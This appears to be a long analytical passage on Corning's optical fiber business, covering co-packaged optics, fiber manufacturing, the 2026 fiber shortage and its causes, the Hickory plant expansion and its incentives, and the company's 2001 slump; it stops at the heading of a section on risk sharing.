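Co-packaged optics is the technology most likely to bring fiber closer to the GPUs. It places the parts that turn electrical signals into light in the same package as a switch or processor chip. In an ordinary switch, the signal first crosses the circuit board to a transceiver at the front panel. It weakens on the way, and the transceiver often needs electronics that use a lot of power to restore it. Co-packaged optics shortens the electrical path from many centimeters to a few millimeters or centimeters, so less of the signal is lost.

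Weeks's claims about power depend on this short path. On the call with analysts, he said the advantage was "greater than three times" even for very short links, and could reach 20 times or more over longer distances or at higher data rates. He had given CNBC a range that started at five times. Corning's *Why a 175-Year-Old Glassmaker Is Suddenly an AI Superstar* (2026) quotes him giving The Wall Street Journal the same two figures he gave analysts. The lower figure is more relevant to the scale-up network because its links are short.

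Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for copper instead. In March 2024 he said that using copper for the scale-up links in a 72-GPU rack saved the power that optical transceivers would have used, about 20 kilowatts or a sixth of the rack's power. Both men could be right, because Huang was talking about plug-in transceivers, while Weeks was describing optics placed very close to the chip.

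Copper cables also have no lasers that can fail. A technician can replace a broken transceiver in about a minute. A fault inside a chip package can be much more expensive to repair, although some designs keep the laser outside the package. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building A Production-Ready Optically Connected Rack For AI Scale-Up* lists cooling, servicing and fiber management among the practical problems with co-packaged optics in production. The article describes a rack from Ayar Labs and Wiwynn, which sell the technology and have an interest in presenting these problems as solvable.

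Plug-in optics could also compete with co-packaged optics. Andreas Bechtolsheim, co-founder of the network equipment maker Arista, is promoting XPO, a liquid-cooled transceiver module that fits four times as much capacity into a switch's front panel as the current standard. More than 60 vendors have endorsed it, and the first systems are due in production by 2027. Since XPO can also serve scale-up networks, Corning could sell more fiber there even if co-packaged optics takes longer than expected.

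In Bechtolsheim's example, a cluster has 512 accelerators with 25.6 terabits per second each. At 200 gigabits per second per fiber in each direction, every accelerator would need 256 fibers, 16 times as many as a Catalina GPU needs for its scale-out links. But if each fiber were only five meters long, they would add only about 40 percent to the estimated length of fiber between Hyperion's switches. Much of Corning's revenue from scale-up networks would therefore have to come from connectors and other optical parts, whose sales depend more on the number of fibers than on their length.

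Co-packaged optics was still at an early stage in 2026. Corning supplies optical parts for Broadcom's Bailly, a 51.2-terabit switch that uses the technology, and is working with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries on versions for scale-out and scale-up networks. Keizer wrote in February that analysts expected first adoption in 2026 and meaningful deployments in 2027 and 2028.

Weeks said in October 2025 that, if the technology succeeded, scale-up sales could reach two to three times the size of Corning's existing enterprise business. At that quarter's pace, this would be about $6.6 billion to $10 billion a year. But in January 2026 he told analysts that Corning's growth plan through 2028 did not include significant scale-up revenue, and that the move to fiber might start before the end of 2028 or happen mainly after it. Corning raised its targets again in May 2026, so his January statement may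 not apply to the current plan.

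## How fiber is made and where supply is short

Corning's fiber plant in Concord, North Carolina, is the largest in the world. It makes glass, draws it into fiber, and ships spools holding miles of fiber to cable plants such as the one in Hickory, as PBS Charlotte's *Expanding for AI* shows. Glassmaking, drawing, cabling and connector assembly each need their own equipment, so one step can be short of capacity while another has some to spare.

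### From soot to preform

Fiber begins as a preform, a solid glass rod with the same core and cladding as the finished fiber but about a thousand times as thick. To make one, Corning feeds a silicon compound into a flame, where it turns into fine particles of glass called soot. The soot builds up in layers on the outside of a rotating rod. For the first layers, which become the core, Corning adds a germanium compound, because germanium slows light slightly. The later layers are pure silica and become the cladding. Some other makers deposit the glass on the inside of a tube instead.

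The soot is white, porous and much too impure to carry a signal. Workers take out the rod and heat the soot in a furnace with chlorine gas to remove water, because even a few parts per million would absorb much of the light. At around 1,500 degrees Celsius, the particles fuse into clear glass.

Making preforms requires extremely pure chemicals, equipment to clean the acidic exhaust, and many hours of furnace time for each rod. The preform accounts for most of a fiber's cost, according to 广州日报's *算力成光纤行业第一增长引擎* (2026).

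### Drawing, coating and testing

A furnace several stories up a tower heats the tip of the preform to about 2,000 degrees. The glass softens and a drop falls, pulling a thread behind it. Machines at the bottom keep pulling the thread, speeding up or slowing down to keep it 125 microns thick, an eighth of a millimeter. On the way down, the thread cools and passes through liquid plastic, which ultraviolet lamps harden into a protective coating.

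Drawing a preform into fiber doesn't change the volume of glass, so the length grows with the square of the reduction in width. One meter of a preform 15 centimeters wide becomes (150 ÷ 0.125)² = 1.44 million meters of fiber, or about 900 miles. The 8 million fiber miles that Weeks expects for Meta's Hyperion site would take almost 9 kilometers of such preforms, weighing around 350 metric tons. Twelve towers running continuously could draw that much fiber in about a year at 2 kilometers a minute each, a realistic speed for a modern tower.

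The factory then stretches the entire length of fiber at a set tension so that weak spots break there rather than after installation. It also sends light through each spool to measure how much is lost.

### Cabling and connectors

At the cable plant, machines color the fibers so that technicians can tell them apart. The machines then bundle the fibers and form a plastic jacket around the bundle. Many large cables contain ribbons, rows of fibers, often 12, bonded side by side. A technician can join all the fibers in a ribbon at once, which saves weeks of work on a cable with thousands of fibers.

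To fit a connector, a worker or machine strips the coating from the fiber, glues the bare glass into a precisely drilled holder, polishes the end and checks it under a microscope. This work needs more labor and less heavy equipment than glassmaking.

The glass in Corning's Contour fiber has the usual diameter, so a mile of it uses about as much preform as a mile of ordinary fiber. To produce more of the Contour range, Corning needs suitable coating, cabling and connector lines. It needs more preforms only if it cannot divert them from other products.

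### How long new capacity takes

New preform capacity takes 18 to 24 months to build, according to the market researcher TrendForce and industry sources that Tom's Hardware cites. *AI引爆光纖荒！供應吃緊至2028年 電信商長約搶貨* (蘇, 2026) reports that TrendForce attributes the wait to installing the deposition equipment and setting up the process. The maker then has to adjust the line, raise its output and get customers to approve the fiber. 广州日报 reports that it usually takes more than two years to go from decision to useful output.

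Fiber prices began rising in the fourth quarter of 2025, so a company that started expanding immediately would have little new fiber to sell before the end of 2027. By July 2026, the Chinese maker FiberHome was expanding its preform capacity, and companies from other industries, including the equipment maker Han's Laser, had been drawn in by the boom, according to DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026). 广州日报 expects new preform capacity to arrive between late 2027 and 2028. In the same article, Wen Ku, who heads the China Communications Standards Association, warned that enough capacity could arrive at once in two or three years to push prices down.

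### Prices and delivery times in 2026

By December 2025, at least one major manufacturer had sold its fiber through the end of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *How will fiber and equipment vendors meet the increased demand* (2025). Trade reports from January 2026 put the price increase for G.652.D, the standard fiber in telecom networks, at 75 percent. Buyers of ribbon cable faced lead times of more than 60 weeks in early 2026.

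By May, the Chinese makers Hengtong and FiberHome were running at full capacity, and major Chinese makers had orders into early 2027. Large buyers were waiting 20 weeks and smaller ones up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware.

In China, how much prices rose depended on the type of fiber. G.657.A2, the main type for dense cabling inside data centers, tolerates tighter bends than G.652.D. The fiber prices below come from 广州日报, and the preform prices from 每经网's *光棒个别类型较年初涨价逾五倍 供应紧缺或将延续至2027年* (2026).

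| Price per kilometer of fiber, in yuan | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G.652.D fiber | under 20 | nearly 100 |
| G.657.A2 fiber | 32 | 240 |
| G.657.A2 preform, per kilometer it can yield | 22 to 30 | 160 |

The gap between the price of G.657.A2 fiber and the price of its preform grew from at most 10 yuan to about 80. If only preforms had been in short supply, their owners should have captured most of the increase, so drawing capacity for this type was probably short too. However, most large fiber makers use their own preforms, so quoted preform prices may reflect only a small market.

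Tom's Hardware gives a much lower world price, about $6.30 per fiber kilometer, up 70 percent from $3.70 in 2021. The figure appears to be old, because the same two prices circulated during a shortage in 2022. In mid-2026, 100 yuan was worth about $14.

The market was still tight in October, when TrendForce estimated that world demand for fiber would reach 577 million kilometers in 2026, exceeding supply by 180 million. Factories were using 92 percent of their capacity, and stocks had dropped from four months of supply in 2024 to one. TrendForce expected average prices to rise more than fivefold from 2025 for bend-resistant data center fiber, about 3.7 times for mainstream telecom fiber, and 2.8 times for the fiber in high-capacity routes between data centers.

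Factories will make about 397 million kilometers of fiber this year, if the shortfall is the difference between demand and output. Running them at 100 percent of capacity instead of 92 percent would add only about 35 million kilometers, a fifth of the shortfall.

The market may have stopped getting tighter. In October some large makers had orders into the first quarter of 2027, roughly the same date Chinese makers had reported in May. Order books therefore reached about eight months ahead in spring and no more than five in autumn. They may also have been shorter because makers were refusing to commit further ahead while prices were rising.

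On December 1, the Chinese maker YOFC, the world's second largest by market share, told investors that its capacity use was still high. 陈 (2026) reported in *两连板后续涨！1300亿市值长飞光纤最新回应* that YOFC's sales volumes and average prices in 2026 were well above those of 2025. Net profit for the first nine months was 6.1 billion yuan, about 13 times the figure a year earlier, while revenue less than doubled. Profit can grow that much faster than revenue only when prices rise far more than costs.

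Forecasts for the end of the shortage have moved later. In June, several listed Chinese companies expected it to last into 2027. By October, TrendForce expected it to last at least until 2028. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) gave the same date in November, but the 50 percent price increase and 12-to-15-month waits it describes are for network equipment, not fiber.

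### How much of the shortage is due to AI

Data centers are the fastest-growing source of fiber demand. They used under 5 percent of the world's fiber in 2024, and their demand grew about 76 percent in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy CRU cited by Tom's Hardware. TrendForce puts their share at 18 to 20 percent in 2026 and expects 30 to 35 percent in 2027. Hyperion's 8 million miles of fiber would equal about 2 percent of one year's world demand, though its construction is spread over many years.

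But even 20 percent of demand is only about 115 million kilometers, well below the 180 million kilometer shortfall that TrendForce reports. By these figures, fiber would still be short if data centers bought none. TrendForce may count some of the long-distance fiber that connects AI sites as telecom demand. Buyers who fear a shortage also tend to order early or from several suppliers at once, which makes demand look larger than it is.

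Demand from data centers also reduces the supply of ordinary fiber. As makers switch preform lines to more expensive types, they produce less G.652.D, and its price rises even if telecom companies buy no more than before. A kilometer of G.657.A2 sold for about 1.6 times as much as one of G.652.D in early 2025 and 2.4 times as much by mid-2026, which gave makers more reason to switch. This shift in production is probably the main reason the data center boom has raised prices for rural telephone companies that use a different fiber.

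### Military drones

Many drones in the war in Ukraine trail a thin fiber that carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. Each flight typically uses 5 to 20 kilometers of fiber, most of which stays on the battlefield. The American Ceramic Society calls this demand the main cause of the surge in fiber prices, while TrendForce attributes the shortage to AI data centers.

TrendForce's account fits the available numbers better. If each drone flight uses 20 kilometers of fiber, armies would need 5 to 6 million flights a year to use as much as data centers do. The American Ceramic Society gives no total for drones, but it cites a Ukrainian report of "millions of kilometers" of fiber lying in Ukraine. Even 10 million kilometers would be less than 2 percent of world demand in 2026.

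The timing also suggests that data centers drove the price increase. Fiber-guided drones appeared in large numbers in August 2024, but G.657.A2 still cost only 32 yuan in early 2025, and prices did not start their sustained rise until the end of that year.

Drones could still affect prices more than their share of demand suggests. They need the same bend-resistant family of fiber as data centers, and an army at war is likely to pay the market price, however high. Drones have probably worsened the shortage of that type, but they are unlikely to be its main cause.

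### US broadband subsidies

The federal Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), created in 2021, provides $42.45 billion to connect homes and businesses that lack good internet service. It gives the money to states, which choose providers to build the networks. Many in the industry expected it to cause a surge in demand for fiber.

BEAD has so far been too slow to explain much of the shortage. In September 2026, states were still waiting for federal guidance before they could spend $21 billion, about half of the program's funding, according to *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (Pope, 2026). The government also dropped the program's preference for fiber in June 2025, which gave cheaper wireless and satellite services a better chance of funding. Because BEAD rules generally require American-made fiber, the program can have had little direct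 effect on prices in China.

It could matter more in 2027 if funded projects start ordering before new preform capacity opens. Their orders would add to demand in the United States, where the domestic requirement leaves these projects few suppliers.

### Germanium

Nearly all standard fiber depends on germanium, of which China is the largest producer. By a rough calculation, a kilometer of ordinary fiber contains about 6 milligrams of germanium, so Hyperion's 8 million miles would hold only around 75 kilograms. Factories use considerably more than that because some of the germanium vapor never settles on the preform.

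The price of germanium rose by more than 80 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a headline on 每经网, and listed Chinese companies gave raw material costs as one reason for higher preform prices. But each kilometer of fiber contains so little germanium that its price can explain only a small part of a fivefold increase in the price of fiber. Losing germanium supplies altogether would be much more serious. Makers can leave the core pure and add fluorine to the cladding instead, as they do for some undersea fiber, but this costs more, and they could not convert every plant quickly.

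In December 2024, China banned exports of germanium to the United States in principle. In November 2025, it suspended the ban through November 27, 2026. Three days before the suspension was to expire, the commerce ministry extended it to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exports to US military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the newspaper that the extension showed goodwill and flexibility.

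The first suspension lasted a year, but the extension lasts only two months, and a preform plant takes about two years to build. American fiber makers can buy Chinese germanium for now, with an export license, but cannot count on it for the life of the factories they are planning. They need only small quantities, so stockpiling is practical.

### Was there enough ordinary fiber?

In January 2026, Weeks told analysts that the world had enough ordinary fiber and that the tight supply was in Corning's new high-density products. Broadband builders and analysts, however, were describing a general shortage. In May, Hengtong's *Optical Fiber Shortage 2026* (2026) said that buyers in China, North America and parts of Europe often could not get fiber in time even when they accepted the price. Hengtong sells fiber, so it benefits when buyers hurry, and Weeks had a reason to emphasize demand for Corning's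 newest and most expensive products.

The two accounts could both have been true in January because they cover different things. Weeks was comparing ordinary fiber worldwide with a product range that only Corning makes, while the builders were talking about what they could get delivered at a particular place and date. A world surplus does not help an American builder whose subsidy requires domestic fiber, or one who needs a finished ribbon cable when the bottleneck is in cabling.

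But Weeks's claim about ordinary fiber was already doubtful, because the price of G.652.D rose 75 percent in the same month, which is unusual for a product in ample supply. By October, the claim was no longer true, as stocks were at one month's supply and telecom fiber sold for several times its 2025 price.

The second half of his statement has proved more accurate. In its December notice, YOFC, a Corning competitor, described supply as tight for new types of fiber and cable for AI data centers but did not mention ordinary fiber. High prices have also led China to export more fiber. The value of its fiber and cable exports rose 351 percent in the first seven months of 2026 and the average price rose 204 percent, according to 广州日报, which implies that the volume grew by almost half. Buyers who are free to import can therefore often get ordinary fiber if they pay enough.

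### Rural broadband and smaller buyers

When a factory is full, a contract that reserves capacity for one buyer leaves less fiber for the others. Based on TrendForce's estimates, if buyers representing half of world demand had reserved everything they needed, the other half would receive less than 40 percent of what it wanted. The real split is unknown, but wait times show the same effect, with large buyers waiting 20 weeks and small ones up to a year.

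Telecom companies have responded by reserving fiber too. AT&T agreed in September to buy more than $3 billion of it from Corning (Blackman, 2026, *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning*). Such contracts protect the large carriers' supply but leave less for cooperatives and small local providers, which rarely buy enough to negotiate their own.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from electric cooperatives, member-owned utilities that often build rural internet networks. Nearly a third of the 63 that won BEAD money had withdrawn by September, and more were considering it, according to *Nearly One in Three Co-ops Turning Down BEAD Money, NRECA Says* (Neenan, 2026). The figures come from NRECA, the cooperatives' trade group, in a letter asking the government to change the program. NRECA members said one provider's price for American-made fiber rose 40 percent in August alone. That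 is a single case, but it suggests that US prices were still climbing in late summer.

*In Maryland and Minnesota, a Cheaper BEAD is Costing More* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Maryland's broadband director said in November that construction costs had risen 40 percent since June 2025, and in some cases 70 percent. The price of fiber cannot account for most of that increase. In a cable with 48 fibers, a rise from 20 to 100 yuan per kilometer of fiber adds roughly $900 a mile, while burying the cable usually costs tens of thousands of dollars a mile. American-made fiber costs more than Chinese fiber, but labor and digging would still make up most of the bill. A late delivery can hurt a rural builder more than a higher price, because crews and permits have to wait for the cable.

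Data center projects also compete for those crews. Kendall (2026) reports in *AI fiber build-out undermines rural BEAD skills-drive* that AT&T and Meta are hiring thousands of fiber technicians, which draws skilled workers away from rural projects. Kendall expects the pressure to get worse in 2027.

Large fiber orders can also help other network users. The telecom company Lumen said in August that it was laying fiber for regional connections alongside strands that hyperscalers had reserved (Neenan, 2026, *AI Buildout Worsening Supply Costs, Permit Worries, ISPs Say*). Digging is the expensive part, so adding strands to the same trench costs relatively little. The extra strands could give small providers near those routes a cheaper link to the wider internet, but the providers would still have to find fiber for lines to customers' homes.

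## The factory expansion in North Carolina

Corning makes fiber at two plants in North Carolina, in Concord and Wilmington. It turns fiber into cable at five others in Hickory, Newton and Winston-Salem, a company spokesman told Construction Dive. The project most directly tied to Meta is in Hickory, where Corning broke ground in March 2026 on a building next to two cable plants it already runs. The new building will make cable, not fiber, so its output will depend on how much fiber Corning's other plants can supply.

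### Old plants and the new building

The Concord plant originated in a 1997 agreement between Cabarrus County, the city of Concord and Corning. It is in Midland, a small town nearby, so it is referred to as both the Concord plant and the Midland plant. In 2017 Corning committed $109 million to expanding its operations in Cabarrus County and $67 million to a new cable plant in Newton, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. Corning's plan to expand across the state may well include the existing Concord plant, but the announcements of the Meta agreement contain no figure for it.

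The "Hickory" plant in those announcements is a campus in the Trivium Corporate Center, a 389-acre business park that the city of Hickory and Catawba County developed together. Corning announced a $60 million cable plant there in 2018 and a $150 million expansion in 2021, according to the City of Hickory's *Trivium Corporate Center*. Lightwave's *Corning, Meta begin North Carolina cable manufacturing facility expansion* (2026) reported that Corning opened the campus in March 2023.

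Reports mix up these sites partly because Corning's lots at Trivium have street addresses in Newton. Converge Digest's *Corning opens new optical cable factory in North Carolina* explains that Corning also has a separate cable plant in Newton and an older one elsewhere in Hickory. The spokesman's total of five cable plants makes sense if the two at Trivium are counted as separate plants.

The new building will stand on Lot 11, about 33 acres behind the existing Trivium plants. When local officials approved the project in October 2025, Corning had not decided whether to build there or extend an existing plant, but it expected to add about 250,000 square feet either way. It later chose a new building of more than 275,000 square feet, according to Wirenet's *Corning Hickory fiber plant expansion targets AI data center demand*. Both "new plant" and "expanded plant" are fair descriptions because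 Corning is adding a new building to an existing campus.

| Site | Product | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concord (Midland) | Fiber | Existing plant |
| Wilmington | Fiber | Existing plant, with a $585 million expansion announced in October 2026 |
| Trivium, Lots 1R and 10 | Cable | Existing plants, which may also get new equipment |
| Trivium, Lot 11 | Cable | New building, begun in March 2026 |
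| Newton, Winston-Salem and the older Hickory site | Cable | Existing plants |

### From the October plan to construction

The plan first became public as "Project Surge". On October 15, 2025, the Hickory city council, the county commissioners and the business park's board met jointly to consider it. According to minutes from the City of Hickory (2025), nobody spoke for or against it at the public hearing, all three bodies approved it unanimously, and the meeting lasted 24 minutes.

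Corning agreed to invest at least $170 million and could invest up to $267.9 million. At the maximum, about $33 million would go into land and buildings and $235 million into production equipment. Corning also promised at least 132 jobs with an average salary above $65,000. It must complete both the investment and the hiring by December 31, 2027, according to Catawba County's *Joint Meeting and Public Hearings* (2025).

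When Corning and Meta announced their supply agreement three months later, Corning gave no dollar figure for the factory expansion, so the October range is still the only public figure for the Hickory project's cost. Some later reports gave only the top of that range. The local radio station WACB, for example, described the groundbreaking as the start of a $267 million project, although Corning can meet its obligations by spending almost $100 million less.

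Corning broke ground on March 31, 2026, and little public information about progress at the site has appeared since. The previous expansion at Trivium took about 18 months from its announcement to the opening of the campus, and Corning was able to move into a building that a developer had put up without a tenant. Eighteen months from the groundbreaking would be the end of September 2027, three months before the deadline.

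On October 21, 2026, Corning also said it would spend $585 million on its Wilmington fiber plant and add 414 jobs over five years, according to WWAY's *Corning announces $585 million Wilmington expansion, adding 414 jobs* (2026). That investment is more than twice the maximum for Trivium. If the project includes new preform capacity, which usually takes 18 to 24 months to build, the additional fiber would become available between April and October 2028. Until then, the new cable lines in Hickory will have to rely mostly on fiber from existing capacity or other expansions.

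### Will Hickory be the world's largest cable plant?

Ellis reports in *Corning plans massive Hickory expansion after $6 billion deal with Meta* that Weeks told CNBC in January the expansion would make Hickory the largest fiber-optic plant in the world. He presumably meant cable, because Hickory does not make fiber. That would fit Concord's reputation as the largest fiber plant.

Other sources differ on how the Hickory plant ranks in size. PBS Charlotte, reporting on the groundbreaking, described it as already the world's largest facility of its kind. Wirenet expects it to become one of the largest cable sites in the world, while Optics & Photonics News' *Corning and Meta make fiber deal for up to US$6 billion* (2026) predicts that it will be "one of the largest" in the United States. Corning's own press release made a weaker claim than Weeks did, referring to "two of the world's largest"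 fiber and cable facilities in the state without ranking them.

Weeks's claim is a forecast about an unfinished building, and none of these accounts gives an output figure, such as fiber miles of cable per year, that could be compared with other plants. Competitors are growing too, with Prysmian adding about 385 jobs in the same county, based on payroll figures from the North Carolina Department of Commerce (2026).

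### What the city and county are paying

Corning receives Lot 11 free. The park had listed it at $95,000 an acre, or $3.1 million total. For five years, Corning will also get back 57.5 percent of the new property tax the project generates, up to $2.7 million from the county and $3.1 million from the city, according to *Corning to expand operations in Trivium with plans to add 132 jobs* (2025) from Catawba County EDC, the county's economic development agency.

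The package is worth up to $8.9 million. That is about 3 percent of the maximum investment, or $67,000 per promised job, slightly more than a year's salary. If Corning invests only the minimum, the tax grants should shrink roughly in proportion, and the total would be closer to $6.8 million.

Corning gets the land at the start but receives the grants only after it pays its taxes and certifies its investment and hiring. It must keep the jobs for at least six years. If it falls short, it must repay incentives on terms set in the contract.

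The local governments expect a net gain. The maximum grants imply about $10 million of new property tax over five years, of which the city and county would keep $4.3 million. Subtracting the listed price of the land leaves a little over $1 million. They would keep all the tax once the grants ended. Depreciation of the equipment will reduce these amounts, but Scott Millar, president of the EDC, said the land cost the park much less than its listed price.

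This calculation treats all the new tax as a result of the incentives, which is correct only if Corning would otherwise have built elsewhere. Millar told the meeting that Trivium was competing with Corning's other sites in North Carolina and elsewhere in the country. He also called Lot 11 an optimal site for Corning because of its nearby plants, and said the lot's long, narrow shape and its neighbors limited its other uses. Corning might therefore have chosen the lot even if the incentive had been smaller.

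Wilmington's terms suggest that this is possible. New Hanover County approved $3 million for the expansion there (WWAY, *New Hanover County approves $3 million incentive for Corning expansion*, 2026), and the city added $2 million (Doherty, *Wilmington City Council approves $2 million in incentives for proposed Corning expansion*, 2026). The total comes to about $12,000 per job, less than a fifth of the maximum at Trivium.

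The city and county documents for Trivium do not include a state grant, although the EDC lists the state's commerce department among the organizations involved. The state did support the 2021 expansion with a grant tied to the tax revenue from new jobs, according to Area Development's *Corning Incorporated Expands Hickory, North Carolina, Operations*. The state is also giving Prysmian $1 million for its expansion, provided the company meets its targets first.

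### How many jobs?

In January, Corning said that the agreement would support a 15 to 20 percent increase in its North Carolina workforce and help "sustain" more than 5,000 workers. Corning would be adding about 650 to 830 jobs if the 5,000 includes the new workers, or 750 to 1,000 if it doesn't.

The higher range is correct. In its announcement of the groundbreaking, Corning (2026) wrote that it "currently employs" more than 5,000 people in the state, and Ellis likewise expected the total to approach 6,000. Corning has been less consistent about how certain the increase is. In its January release, it linked the agreement to "projected" growth, which could include hiring that it had already planned. In its March announcement, it said that the expansion "could" produce the increase, and in an April post, Corning's Mike O'Day said that the expansion "will support" the increase.

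The 132 jobs promised at Trivium are 13 to 18 percent of the 750 to 1,000 total. A speaker at the groundbreaking told PBS Charlotte that Corning would hire "well over 130" people there. Even if Corning hired 200, at least 550 jobs would have to come from other plants.

Corning's job claim warrants caution, given what other projects cost per job. Trivium will cost between $1.3 million and $2 million per promised job, and Wilmington about $1.4 million. At Trivium's ratio, 750 to 1,000 jobs would require roughly $1 billion to $2 billion, far more than Corning had announced for the state when it made the claim. However, Corning could hire more people per dollar by adding shifts at existing plants or expanding labor-intensive connector assembly.

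Later announcements make the claim harder to check. In June, Corning said that its agreement with Amazon would create 1,000 jobs in North Carolina, some of them in Concord, Hickory and Newton, according to WSOC-TV's *New jobs coming to NC as Amazon teams up with Corning* (2026). The top of Meta's range, the Amazon jobs and the Wilmington jobs add up to about 2,400, almost half of the current workforce. Some of these jobs are probably counted more than once, because a worker on a shared production line can serve several customers. The Trivium and Wilmington numbers, which total 546, are easier to verify because they are for particular sites.

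### How much of this did Meta cause?

The Hickory project in the January announcement was the same one Corning had announced in October. Corning spokesman John Arwood told Construction Dive that the earlier plan was part of the Meta announcement. In October, Corning had referred only to its "customers" without naming Meta.

Corning may already have been negotiating with Meta by then. Millar, who had presented the incentives to local officials, told Ellis that Meta had made "one of the primary commitments" that facilitated the expansion. His wording implies that other commitments mattered too. An article on the Catawba County EDC website went further and presented the expansion as a result of the Meta deal.

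Jack Gold's view that the deal was a good "excuse" to announce the expansion is also plausible, because Corning had other reasons to expand. Fierce Network reported that Corning was preparing to make hollow-core fiber, which guides light through air instead of glass, for Microsoft at its North Carolina factories. *Corning and Amazon Strike Multibillion Dollar Deal* (Optics & Photonics News, 2026) reported that Corning agreed with Nvidia in May to increase Corning's US fiber capacity by more than 50 percent. Corning had also expanded Trivium before, to meet demand that it attributed in 2021 to network operators, "in particular AT&T".

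The amounts also suggest that Corning did not need all of Meta's business to justify the building. The maximum investment at Trivium equals 4.5 percent of the agreement's $6 billion ceiling. At the optical business's 2025 net margin of about 17 percent, Corning would earn back that investment on $1.6 billion of sales, although making those products also requires investment in fiber and connectors.

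Corning would probably have added cable capacity without Meta, because many other large buyers signed agreements within months. Meta's commitment more likely affected the timing, by letting Corning start before those agreements were complete. Its effect on Corning's other plants is harder to judge. The Wilmington expansion, for instance, came after the Nvidia and Amazon agreements, so it is difficult to credit to Meta alone.

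### The case for domestic supply

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in the January release that the agreement would create skilled jobs, strengthen local economies and help secure the American lead in AI. He told CNBC that Meta wanted a domestic supply chain to support its Ohio and Louisiana sites.

Kaplan manages Meta's relations with governments, and Dan Sachs, the executive Meta quoted at the groundbreaking, works on state and local policy. Meta needs permits, electricity and political goodwill for its data centers, so being associated with factory jobs helps it. This helps explain why Meta publicized a cable purchase so heavily, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

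Foreign export controls, new import duties and shipping delays are less likely to interrupt deliveries from a US factory. The American-made rule for federal broadband subsidies does not cover Meta's privately funded data centers, so Meta can choose imports if they are cheaper or arrive sooner. But during a shortage, reserved capacity matters more than the factory's location. Rural cooperatives that must buy American fiber have faced rising prices, and Jeff Heynen of Dell'Oro expected supply to stay tight even after Corning's new facilities opened.

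The supply chain is also less domestic than Kaplan's argument suggests. American fiber plants still need germanium, whose export China can restrict, and Corning makes some of its connectors and hardware abroad. *Corning starts optical connectivity output in western India, plans larger adjacent plant* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the company had begun making connectivity products in Pune and planned a bigger plant next door by 2027. Corning could sell the Indian products in other countries and keep its American output for US customers, but it has not publicly promised Meta's sites an entirely American product.

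It is not clear how much fiber Corning imports. The question came up on its January call with analysts, but managers gave no specific answer, according to a summary in Statementdog's *康寧 (GLW) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

Neither company mentioned tariffs when announcing the agreement or the groundbreaking. A tariff on foreign fiber would help Corning by making its competitors' products more expensive in the United States, but Meta would be protected from higher prices only if its contract limited them. Tariffs on imported connectors, chemicals or machinery would raise Corning's costs, including the cost of equipping the new building in Hickory.

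## Who bears the cost if demand falls

Corning has to build and equip its new cable plant in Hickory before Meta buys most of the cable. If Meta and Corning's other big customers then cut their spending, Corning could be left paying for idle machines. This happened to the company in 2001, and the experience probably shaped the agreements it signs today.

### The last fiber boom

In February 2000, Corning's board approved $750 million to raise fiber capacity by more than half, with work at Wilmington, Concord and a plant in Australia, according to Photonics Online's *Corning to Increase Fiber Manufacturing Capacity by 50% with $750 Million Investment* (2000). In December it approved another $450 million for Concord. According to Lyne's *$450 Million Expansion Takes Corning's Tar Heel Investment Tally to $1 Billion* (2000), Corning planned to add 25 percent to its fiber capacity each year through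 2004, which would have multiplied it by about 2.4. Corning expected to employ more than 6,500 people in North Carolina, compared with more than 5,000 today.

Forecasts at the time supported the plan. The research firm RHK expected annual sales of optical networking equipment to rise from $48 billion in 2000 to $90 billion in 2003. A Corning executive also cited large contracts with network operators.

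Many of those operators had borrowed heavily to build their networks, and in 2001 lenders stopped financing them. Converge Digest (2003) reported Corning's estimate that the world fiber market shrank by about half in 2002, to 55 million kilometers, and by about 65 percent in North America. Internet traffic kept growing, and Corning still expected demand for network capacity to rise by 60 to 80 percent a year through 2006. But operators had plenty of unused fiber in the ground, and better equipment let them send more data through each strand.

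In its annual report for 2002, Corning (2003) gave these figures for the last year of the boom and the two years that followed:

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $6.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Gross margin | 42% | 30% | 19% |
| Capital spending | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Net profit or loss | $0.4 billion profit | $5.5 billion loss | $1.3 billion loss |
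| Employees | 40,400 | 30,300 | 23,200 |

According to Corning (2002), the company began closing seven major factories and cutting about 12,000 jobs in the second half of 2001, and it temporarily idled most of its fiber plants that winter. In its results for the end of 2002, Corning (2003) announced that it was permanently closing its fiber factories in Australia and Germany and mothballing Concord. Of the three sites in the February 2000 plan, only Wilmington was still making fiber. Corning believed it could restart Concord within six to nine months of a decision to do so.

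Corning's shares fell from $113 in 2000 to $1.10 in October 2002, according to The Vindicator's *CORNING INC. Glass company refuses to be shattered*. That is a fall of 99 percent, which CNBC reports as "over 90%". Columbia CaseWorks, which publishes business school case studies, says the company faced the threat of bankruptcy. Corning stopped paying dividends and sold its precision lens business for up to $850 million to raise cash.

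Most of the 2001 loss came from acquisitions. Corning had bought several makers of optical components at boom prices, and it wrote off about $4.76 billion of what it had paid. It wrote down much less plant and equipment in that year's restructuring, $542 million. Corning is now growing mainly by building its own factories, so a slump should not produce a loss on the same scale. It is also investing less relative to its size. Capital spending was 29 percent of sales in 2001, while the $1.7 billion that Corning planned in January for 2026 was about 10 percent of its 2025 sales.

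The fall in gross margin is a better guide to what a slump would do today. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of making the products. A fiber plant must pay for its equipment, maintenance and much of its staff even when it runs at half capacity, so each kilometer of fiber costs more to make just as prices are falling.

Corning's contracts from the boom gave it little protection. Major customers for its optical components canceled orders, and by the end of 2002 several customers had filed for bankruptcy. In early 2002 Corning warned investors that competition might force it to lend customers the money to buy its products, whereas customers now pay it in advance.

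### How Corning shares the risk

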